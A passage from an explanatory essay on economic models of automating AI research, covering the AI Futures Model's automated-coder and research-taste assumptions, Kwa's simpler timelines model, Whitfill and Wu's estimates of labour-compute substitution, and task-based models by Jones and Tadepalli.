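That ceiling depends heavily on ρ. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes an argument that starts from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval in 2014 estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. This corresponds to ρ = −0.4, which lowers the ceiling from 87 to about 6. Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, but the person who made the argument knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. The economists Whitfill and Wu have tried to make one from companies' data.

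An α of 0.5 also sets the ceiling on research speed too high. The AI Futures Project estimated this ceiling directly, by asking how fast research would go with infinite coding labour. Its 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the present speed. The geometric mean of those endpoints is 20, which corresponds to an α of about 0.63 when ρ = −0.155.

This α of 0.63 is a reconstruction, but it agrees with two other numbers. With a tenth of the experiment compute, it gives 37% of the normal research speed, close to the 40% in *AI 2027*. The model's median estimate was that the AI tools of early 2026 were equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers. With this α, that makes research 1.11 times as fast, and Lifland gave 1.1 as the model's figure for current software research.

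| Speedup of coding labour | Throughput if α = 0.5 | Throughput if α = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.9× | 2.1× |
| 32× | 4.5× | 2.9× |
| 100× | 6.7× | 3.9× |
| 1,000× | 13× | 6.0× |
| Unlimited | 87× | 20× |

The ceiling on throughput has little effect at any realistic coding speed, since even a thousandfold speedup leaves throughput at less than a third of its maximum. The gains from faster coding are small because returns diminish at every speed, and they would diminish almost as quickly under Cobb-Douglas, which has no ceiling.

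### The automated coder

The model's main milestone for coding is the automated coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. More formally, agents running on 5% of the company's computing power must do as much coding on their own as its current human staff would do without AI.

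This is an easier target than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*, which had to outdo the human coders 30-fold in both speed and number. But agents that only match the human staff when working alone can contribute much more when people do the tasks the agents are worst at. In an update later in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated a 32-fold coding speedup at the milestone in the model's median case. Kokotajlo uses 20-fold, because the model leaves out cases where AI can do a coding task but less efficiently than a person.

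These speedups apply only to coding. With α = 0.63 and the same chips and research taste, a 32-fold speedup in coding makes research 2.9 times as fast, and a 20-fold speedup makes it 2.6 times as fast. If the 32 means more coders instead of faster coding, the exponent of 0.5 reduces it to 5.7, and research goes only 1.8 times as fast. The update describes the number as a speedup for engineers, so 2.9 is the more natural estimate.

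This result is also uncertain because it depends on the effect of infinite coding labour. The 32-fold speedup in coding makes research 1.3 times as fast if the true ceiling is 2, and 5.5 times as fast if it is 201. The fivefold speedup in *AI 2027* is therefore still possible under the new equations, but only if the ceiling is near the optimistic end of the guesses.

More chips would also make automated coding more valuable. A company with ten times today's experiment compute and the same human coders would be held back more by a shortage of code than companies are now. The same 32-fold speedup would make its research 3.5 times as fast as it would be without AI.

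These equations leave out the time people spend thinking. L covers only coding, and T is the quality of each choice, regardless of how many there are. If throughput triples, the same researchers have to choose and interpret about three times as much experimental work, and in the model they do it as well as before. They no longer write code, so if coding used to take half their hours, they can now think for twice as long. But at 2.9 times the old throughput, they still have about a third less thinking time per unit of experimental work.

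At the AC milestone that is a tolerable approximation, especially if agents help read the results, but it gets worse as throughput grows. The estimate of 2.9 is best read as the research speed possible with the available chips, provided that human attention keeps up.

### How the model treats research taste

In the model, research taste is lognormally distributed among people, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, has a taste of 3.7 and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. By the later update, Lifland had raised the 3.7 to 4.

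The model measures AI research taste on the same scale as human taste, in standard deviations above the human median. AI taste rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. When an AI system's taste exceeds a researcher's, the AI takes over that person's choices of experiments. The company's overall taste is the average across everyone choosing experiments, human or AI.

At first, AI adds very little to the company's average research taste. If each researcher with worse taste than the AI adopts the AI's choices, an AI with median taste raises the average by about 12%. An AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%, and one at the 99.9th percentile raises it to 3.4 times the human-only average.

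The stage in which humans direct and machines code falls early on this curve. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, AI reaches the taste of a median AI company researcher when coding labour is about 10 times as fast. Throughput would then be about 2.1 times its old level, and the 12% gain in taste would bring the total to 2.4 times. The best human researchers would still make better choices than any AI.

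The next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), must do everything an automated coder (AC) can and also match the research taste of the company's best researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power. How quickly AI gets from AC to SAR depends on how good its taste is at the start, how quickly that taste improves, and how much automated coding has already sped up research.

Taste also makes the fastest takeoffs possible, a takeoff being the rise from automated research to AI far better than the best humans. The benefit of extra coding is limited by the shortage of chips, and the model takes the growth in chips as given. AI taste can keep rising past the human level, although the model includes an eventual limit. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, then with constant chips it grows like S^m, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β).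 Progress speeds up by itself if m is larger than β, and slows down if it is smaller.

In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1) = 1.2 times as long as the one before. Better taste alone therefore isn't enough for an accelerating takeoff in this case, but it is in the 38% of the model's simulations where m is above β. Takeoff can still be quick without this acceleration, because the supply of chips keeps growing.

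There is little evidence for most of this. A survey of 12 people gave some support for the lognormal shape within the human range, but nobody knows whether it holds above that. Kwa pointed out that it would imply that a mind nine standard deviations above the median finds ideas 50 times as good as the median researcher's, and had no idea whether that was right. For the coding stage, only the human range matters.

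### Why the forecast moved back by three to five years

The first version of the new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did. With parameters at their median values, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if AI time horizons grew faster than exponentially, or September 2028 if they didn't. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the longer of these two gaps roughly as follows.

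| Change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New estimates for other parameters, mostly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as a separate input | 1 year |

One of the two causes of the two-year change is that Kokotajlo and Lifland had overlooked diminishing returns in the old timelines model. In that model, if AI doubled research speed, software efficiency grew twice as fast for as long as AI kept helping. In the new model, the boost fades as improvements get harder to find. With chips and staff held constant, even the 2.9-fold speedup at the AC milestone would disappear once software was about 30 times as efficient.

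The old model also overestimated how much early AI systems would speed up research. It used interpolation to estimate the speedup in the years before the superhuman coder. An AI halfway there, on a logarithmic scale of effective compute, provided half of the full speedup, also on a logarithmic scale. If the full speedup is 5, an AI at the halfway point gives a speedup of 2.2. About half of the overestimate came from a bug and the rest from an optimistic choice of method.

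In the new model, most of the speedup comes late. If agents automate half of all coding tasks, coding labour rises 2.8-fold, which is equivalent to coders working 1.7 times as fast, and research goes 1.2 times as fast. At 90% of coding tasks, research goes 1.8 times as fast, and at 99%, 2.9 times. The last few tasks matter so much because human coders can concentrate on them, and because doing more of the other tasks can't make up for them. But a speedup just before the milestone brings it only slightly closer.

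The experiment compute row also partly concerns how much AI helps researchers, because the old timelines model treated labour as the only input to software progress. Together, the two rows account for about three of the five years, and the rest is unrelated to AI's help with research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since reversed some of the delay. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount.

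### Objections to the model

Kwa thought averaging taste across the staff was probably wrong, because the top 0.3% of researchers set directions for everybody else and so surely contribute more than 0.3% of a company's taste. One of the model's authors agreed that a different kind of average would be better, and had meant to change it but ran out of time. A faithful version would have to give each person and each AI a budget of experiment compute.

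The change would matter while humans choose the directions. If a handful of excellent people already make the important choices, the 12% gain from an AI with median taste practically disappears. Matching the best human would also speed up research by less than a factor of 3.4, because the company already gets much of that benefit. The current average therefore makes AI taste look useful a little too early.

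In the same reply, the author noted that the model leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other. A researcher and an AI system probably make different mistakes, so together they may choose better than either would alone. The model assumes that the one with better taste makes the choice and the other adds nothing. This makes the estimates for the human-directed stage too low, by an amount nobody has estimated.

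Another commenter in the discussion objected to treating taste as a general ability, arguing that researchers learn it from experiments and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, faster coding would improve human taste too, since people who see more results learn more quickly which experiments are worth running. The model doesn't include this effect. It seems plausible to me, but a researcher with three times as many results and only twice as much time to think about them may not learn three times as fast.

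Another question was whether a company like Anthropic could move to research some of the computing power it uses to serve millions of users. The model gives training, experiments and automated coders fixed shares of the company's compute. When Kwa asked why the model didn't use the best division, one author answered that they had expected this to affect the results less than other things. The best division was also hard to define. A company that cared only about its model at the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments until some date and then switch entirely to training.

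The equations suggest that automating coding makes adding experiment compute only slightly more attractive, so the authors were right not to worry much about it. With α = 0.63, doubling experiment compute makes research 1.32 times as fast before coding is automated and 1.39 times as fast afterwards. Automated coding and twice the experiment compute would together make research about 4.1 times as fast as today, but the company could have had most of the gain from the extra chips without any coding agents.

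A company with plenty of labour might also change the kind of research it does. Lifland expects it to prefer work that needs few chips, as in *AI 2027*'s list of ways to save compute. The model leaves this out, which is one reason Lifland's personal forecast has a faster takeoff than the model's. Kokotajlo, however, wanted to think more about steps that take time no matter how many chips a company has.

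### Kwa's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa found it hard to understand and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons, since a single parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, Kwa published an eight-parameter model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

Kwa's model has no separate research taste, because Kwa thinks of early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding. It has one kind of labour, and agents gradually take over a share f of all research tasks:

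dS/dt = [P/(1 − f)]^a · C^c · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + [E½/(C·S)]^v)

P is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and E½ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The exponents a and c give the returns to labour and compute. The parameter v sets how quickly automation rises as AI improves. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by between 4.5 and 67.

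People work only on the tasks that agents can't do, so 1/(1 − f) is Amdahl's law with the automated part taking no time. The share f approaches 100% but never reaches it. Kwa deliberately made both assumptions conservative. The AI Futures Model instead allows a little substitution between coding tasks and lets agents eventually take over all of them.

Kwa's model combines labour and compute using the Cobb-Douglas formula, the only change that makes its forecast faster. Lifland had avoided Cobb-Douglas because it implies that a company with infinite compute and a fixed staff would make infinite progress. Kwa didn't find that so implausible, and argued that it hardly matters in practice because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the relevant period.

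The model gives a much smaller speedup from automated coding. If implementation is half of research work and agents do all of it, the automated share *f* is 0.5 and effective labour doubles. Kwa's ranges imply an exponent on labour, *a*, of about 0.1 to 0.35, so software progress goes only 1.07 to 1.27 times as fast. Even with 99% of all research tasks automated, including most of the direction-setting, the direct effect is to make software progress 1.6 to 5 times as fast.

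The difference comes from how the two models treat thinking, the human half of the work. In Kwa's model it holds back everything else, while in the AI Futures Model it doesn't use up any labour. The returns to labour don't explain the difference, because doubling the number of coders makes research 13% faster both in the AI Futures Model with α = 0.63 and in Kwa's formula with a = 0.18.

Kwa's answer is probably too low because it treats the gain in speed from Amdahl's law as a gain in headcount. If doubling people's speed is worth as much as quadrupling their number, as the AI Futures Model's exponent of 0.5 implies, the speedup from automating half the work becomes 1.14 to 1.6.

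Yet Kwa's model gives a similar forecast, with 99% automation in 2032. That forecast doesn't depend on research accelerating much. Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that rate held, with the other parameters in the middle of their ranges, AI would reach 99% automation in late 2031. In the model, automation speeds up research roughly enough to offset the growing difficulty of research and, after 2029, the slower growth of compute.

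Kwa's sensitivity analysis supports the same conclusion. The date depends mostly on how difficult further software progress is (β) and how quickly capability turns into automation (v). Labour's share of research has little effect because labour and compute both grow quickly. Compute growth also contributes more to research output than labour growth does.

Kwa also suggested replacing time horizons with direct estimates of how much AI helps. One of the AI Futures Model's authors doubted at the time that such estimates would be much more precise. By the later update, the AI Futures Project preferred the coding speedup to time horizons and company revenue as a way to predict when the automated coder will arrive. The simplest version of this method assumes that the gain, meaning the amount by which the speedup exceeds 1, doubles every few months. Kokotajlo's medians are a present speedup of 2,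 a doubling time of 5 months and a speedup of 20 at the milestone. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The forecast can be no more reliable than its estimate of the present speedup, for which Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04.

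## Whitfill and Wu's estimate of whether researchers can substitute for computing power

Coding agents give an AI company more research labour but no more chips. If labour can replace experiment compute, research keeps speeding up as the agents improve. Otherwise, it stalls once the chips are fully used. The AI Futures Model relies on a guess about how well labour can replace compute, and Kwa's model assumes the Cobb-Douglas case. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this from the spending of four AI companies.

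Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, that measures how easily labour of any kind replaces computing power. The σ in Kwa's formula for labour output instead measured how easily extra coding replaces thinking. Research effort follows the same kind of CES formula, with research compute, K, and labour as the inputs. The weight on compute, γ, is compute's share of research spending at the start.

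The table shows research effort when labour grows and the chips stay the same. It uses a γ of two thirds, the estimate for OpenAI in Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| σ | 4× labour | 100× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.6× | 4.6× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.8× | 20× | No limit |

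Automated coding alone might give a fourfold gain in labour, which would speed up research by anywhere from nothing to 1.8 times, depending on σ. At a hundredfold gain, the range is from nothing to 20 times. Whitfill and Wu were mainly interested in the larger gains, because they wanted to know whether AI that fully replaces human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion, meaning explosive growth in algorithm quality on a fixed supply of chips. In their model this is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, it happens only if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

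### Inferring σ from what companies buy

When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can't replace one with the other keeps the same amount of compute per employee. A company that can will buy a lot more compute per employee. If companies minimise the cost of their research, then

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of computing. If wages double relative to the price of computing and compute per employee also doubles, σ is 1. If compute per employee quadruples, σ is 2.

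The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced computing at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

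Research compute was the hardest to measure. Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's notable models and divided them by three, because *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They used the same ratio for every company in every year.

The regression gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop research from speeding up.

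### Counting experiments instead of operations

That regression measures compute in raw operations, so a million operations are worth as much to a researcher in 2024 as in 2014. But the models that companies want to improve have grown enormously, and an experiment of a fixed size may tell researchers less and less about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

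E = x·K_research / K_training

Here x accounts for researchers' ability to extrapolate from smaller experiments to the largest training run. If they can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth the size of that run, x is 1,000.

With this change, σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

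An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose that over several years wages stay flat, computing becomes 10 times cheaper, and the largest training run becomes 1,000 times larger. Research compute also grows 1,000-fold, while headcount grows 2.5-fold, so compute per employee rises 400-fold. If compute is measured in operations, it got cheaper, and the company bought so much more that its spending on compute per employee rose 40-fold. A buyer would do this if compute could replace labour, and the implied σ is 2.6. If compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, its price rose 100-fold, because each experiment is 1,000 times larger. The company still spent a growing share of its budget on experiments, as a buyer would if labour could not easily replace them, and the implied σ is 0.2.

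There is some statistical evidence against the first version. If raw operations were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. The second version may still be wrong, since adding a variable to a wrong model can make it worse.

### What 27 observations can show

The regressions have 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu repeated them with different data and methods.

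| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay used to correct for companies' effect on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe all their results as qualitatively similar, but pricing compute differently lowers their estimate of σ to 0.89. Because that is below 1, it implies that researchers and compute are weak complements rather than strong substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

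The near-frontier estimates look steadier, but they depend heavily on the assumed ratio. If research compute is always a third of training compute, and x doesn't change, every company runs the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. If σ were really 0, a company running a constant number of experiments would also have no reason to hire more researchers. Yet by Whitfill and Wu's figures, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Perhaps many of the new staff weren't researchers, or the companies ran more experiments than the ratio implies. If neither is true, then either extra researchers were useful without extra experiments or the companies were learning to extrapolate from smaller ones, and chips limit research less than a σ of 0 suggests.

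Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio of experiment compute to training compute, one to three, is in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, a ratio of nine to one. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since Epoch AI counts as an experiment any training that didn't directly shape a released model. An error that stayed constant over the years wouldn't bias the estimates, because the regression's constant would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time would bias both.

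More data of the same kind would help only a little, because at all four companies chips got cheaper at the same time as training runs got bigger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When Whitfill and Wu account for the uncertainty in their own guesses, the standard errors roughly double, to 0.66 and 0.42. They also treat all labour as alike, so σ describes what happens when a company hires more people, not when agents make its existing staff faster.

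### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Which version to believe depends largely on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of a company's chips. Like Lifland, he expects a company with plenty of labour to move towards research that needs few chips.

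Davidson also argues that experiments need less computing power as software improves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this doesn't help in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, because better algorithms improve the largest training run by the same proportion. The experiments therefore remain as far behind the frontier as before.

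Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

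The compute behind the other innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. Training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. If useful experiments had to keep pace with the frontier, the two rates should be about equal. If size didn't matter, there would be little reason for experiments to grow so quickly. So the truth seems to lie between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. This evidence is rough, because Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and anything the leading companies kept secret. They also count a minor adjustment and the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as one innovation each.

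That last omission matters a lot if a few innovations produced most of the progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model to see how much more compute it needed to perform as well without them. Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency by a factor of less than 10, and they estimated from other research that the ones they hadn't tested added another factor of less than 10.

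They attribute most of the gap to improvements that help more at larger scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, an older kind of network, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolate to the scale of 2023, the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

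This weakens another of Davidson's arguments. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. Davidson reasons that if those experiments were a bottleneck, progress in algorithms would have slowed. But if much of the measured progress came from running the same few algorithms at larger scale, progress could have continued even as discoveries became harder.

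Small experiments can also mislead. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports tests in which advances that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. A team that tried them at only one small size would have rejected them. The same problem affected the rule for dividing compute. An influential 2020 study recommended too little training data for large models, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models it had used.

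Still, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale by comparing models of different sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips. A company may therefore be able to discover a scale-dependent improvement with little computing power, even though it needs a large training run to get the full benefit. Coding agents make such tests easier because they can set up and run the same comparison at many sizes.

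Cunningham and colleagues add that the bias towards large scale may partly reflect what companies wanted. While their training runs kept growing, companies had little reason to look for algorithms that get the most out of small runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they might find more such algorithms.

### The experiment that would measure it

Researchers writing in 2026 haven't settled on a value. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow as frontier models do. In 2025, Davidson estimated that ρ was between −0.2 and 0, or a σ of 0.83 to 1, a range that includes the AI Futures Model's value. Davidson has since argued that recent data rule out strong bottlenecks.

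Compute would still be important if σ were exactly 1, the Cobb-Douglas case. Ho and Whitfill estimate that, with compute at two thirds of research spending, the returns to extra labour in this case would be a third of what they would be without a compute limit. This puts all their central estimates below the level needed for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

Whitfill and Wu planned to replace their regression with randomised trials. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe the fullest version, in which a company would give its teams random amounts of both labour and compute. This would be expensive, but the company could save money by varying the number of AI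 agents instead of the number of people.

The cheapest option is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. Under the CES formula, the three answers would show whether σ is above or below 1. If doubling each input separately gives speedups of 1.2 and 1.4, their product is about 1.7. A joint speedup of 2 would then mean that σ is below 1, because each input is worth more when the other grows too. A joint speedup of 1.5 would mean that σ is above 1.

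A survey would only collect guesses, though, and a short trial could make compute look like a tighter limit than it is. Davidson notes that economists usually find more substitution over long periods than over short ones, probably because firms need time to reorganise around the input that has become plentiful. A research team given a hundred agents, for example, will still be running the same kind of experiments a few days later.

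## Models in which some research tasks stay human

Whitfill and Wu count all research labour as one input, so their σ can't show what happens when agents take over some of the work and people keep the rest. Economists usually handle that case by splitting the work into tasks. Jones does this for research in general, from cancer drugs to software, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025).

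### Jones's task model

Research in this model is a continuous range of tasks, such as defining a question, collecting data and writing up the results. Progress depends on all of them:

dZ/dt = ζ·Z^φ·[∫₀¹ r(j)^ρ dj]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Z is whatever the research improves, such as the efficiency of AI software, and r(j) is the output of task j. ζ is a constant, and φ determines whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. Jones assumes that σ is below 1. The AI Futures Model assumes the same for coding tasks, but Jones applies the formula to all of research, including choosing the question.

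People can do every research task, and machines can do some of them. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives a task to a machine only when the machine is cheaper than a person, and it divides its money between wages and machines to make progress as fast as possible. When the machines improve, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on the machines' tasks and a larger share on the rest.

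A 1% improvement in the machines speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of the research budget. In official statistics, non-labour costs are about a third of research spending, so progress speeds up by about a third of a percent. The effect gets weaker as the machines get better, because their share of the budget shrinks.

### The ceiling

Suppose a staff of size L does all the tasks, and then every task except a share s becomes free. At first the staff spread themselves evenly, so each task gets L and total output is also L. Afterwards, the output of the free tasks grows without limit. Because ρ is negative, r^ρ shrinks to zero for those tasks, and only the human tasks still count in the integral. Each of these now gets L/s, so output is

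Y = [s·(L/s)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = L·s^(−1/(1−σ))

Research labour can therefore become at most s^(−1/(1−σ)) times as productive, which is the product of two gains. People have fewer tasks to do, which multiplies output by 1/s. This is the whole gain under Amdahl's law. The abundance of work on the automated tasks then multiplies output by s^(−σ/(1−σ)). If half the tasks stay human and σ is 0.5, each gain is a factor of 2 and the limit is 4. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

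| Share of tasks that stay human | σ | Other tasks 30× faster | Other tasks 100× faster | Other tasks free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.94× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.86× | 3.31× | 4× |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.7× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 14× | 28× | 100× |

When half the tasks stay human and σ = 0.5, going from a thirtyfold coding speedup to free coding raises output from 2.86 to 4 times its old level. Keeping the thirtyfold speedup but cutting the human share to a tenth raises it to 14 times. So as long as people choose the directions, the size of their share and the ease of substitution matter much more than whether agents code 30 or 300 times faster. Speed matters more once the human share is small. In the bottom row, output is seven times higher with free coding than with a thirtyfold speedup.

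Jones gets a ceiling of the same form, except that s is the share of research spending that goes to the untouched tasks. The main examples use σ = 0.5 and assume that a third of the budget is spent on machines. If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, two thirds of the spending is untouched and research goes 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the others need microscopes or particle accelerators, research goes 1.44 times as fast.

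The ceiling on the speedup rises if AI also takes over tasks that humans do now. If infinitely good machines do a quarter of researchers' present tasks, research can go at most 4 times as fast, and if they do nine tenths, 225 times. But if machines that already do half of all tasks take over the rest without getting any better, research goes only 2.25 times as fast.

Jones also calculates that for a tenfold speedup, AI would have to do at least about half of the researchers' tasks, however good it was at them. With 60% of the tasks automated, AI would have to become about 100 times as productive, and with 80%, about 10 times.

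An AI company still has to pay for chips when coding is free. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute is two thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If coding takes half of the remaining third, making it free leaves five sixths of the spending in place, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 is 1.44 instead of 4. The ceiling would be about 4 again with a σ of 0.87, the AI Futures Model's value for coding labour and chips.

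### Evidence on the strength of the bottlenecks

Jones bases the σ of 0.5 partly on a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Research inputs were complements in every field, and the median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But the study compared teams of different people, so it measured how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, not whether many experiments make up for a hastily chosen question.

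Jones also appeals to history. A computer can invert a large regression matrix in a minute, while an economist working by hand would need a lifetime, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This seems right, but the small share of work affected could explain it even without a low σ. If a task takes up 2% of the work and becomes a million times faster, output rises only 1.3-fold even under Cobb-Douglas. Few economists spent much of their time inverting large matrices by hand. Coding took up far more of AI researchers' time, so the history of computing is weaker evidence about the effect of automating it.

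The third argument, that Amdahl's law is a case of σ = 0.5, doesn't work in Jones's own model. The law is a harmonic average of speeds, which is what σ = 0.5 gives if everybody keeps doing the same tasks. But Jones lets people move to the remaining tasks, and then only σ = 0 gives Amdahl's law.

### When the human share shrinks

Jones changes the share of automated tasks by hand. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes it depend on AI progress, which in turn depends on research. The model has a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips for running agents. If A is the level of AI technology, then

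human-only share of tasks = A^(−μ)

agents' output per unit of computing power = c·A^η

The capability elasticity, μ, measures how quickly AI learns to do new tasks. A 1% rise in A shrinks the human-only share by μ%, so with μ = 0.5 the share halves each time A quadruples. The efficiency elasticity, η, measures how quickly agents get cheaper or better at tasks they can already do. Research effort, R, then improves the technology:

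dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder improvements become, as in the AI Futures Model.

Two limits apply to R. It can't exceed the ceiling set by the human-only tasks, which grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)) as those tasks become fewer. It also can't exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, which eventually grows like A^η. Tadepalli proves that in the long run research effort grows at the slower of these two rates. Progress keeps accelerating on a fixed staff and fixed chips only if both rates are fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty:

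λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

If only the efficiency condition holds, agents become plentiful, but the tasks that still need humans limit how fast research goes. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do nearly everything, but the company has too few agents for all the tasks.

Tadepalli estimates both conditions from recent trends, dividing one side of each condition by the other so that a score above 1 meets it. Efficiency scores 1.07, because agents have been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. Capability scores 3.45. When Tadepalli varies the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, and efficiency has the lower score in 80%. These estimates suggest that agents' efficiency is a more likely obstacle than the tasks AI can't yet do.

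The capability score comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. Under this assumption, the lengths of METR's tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

Task length is a doubtful measure of direction-setting. A researcher may decide in ten minutes which of two experiments to run, but that decision can be harder to automate than a day of coding. METR's tasks are also clearly scoped and automatically scored, so a longer horizon mostly means that agents can carry out longer assignments. The 60% figure could be about right for implementation but far too high for choosing what to implement.

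### If direction-setting never becomes automated

In Tadepalli's formula, the human-only share can fall towards zero. If agents instead take over all the implementation but direction-setting, half of the original work, always stays human, research effort has a limit. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, it can never exceed 5.9 times what the staff could do alone, however cheap the agents get. Because of this limit, and because improvements keep getting harder to find, the growth rate eventually falls towards zero with a fixed staff.

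The boost could still be large while it lasted. If research effort jumped to 5.9 times its old level and stayed there, growth would return to its old rate once agents were about 6.7 times as efficient. That gain equals two years of efficiency progress at the recent pace. To keep growth above the old rate for longer, the company would need more people who can choose directions.

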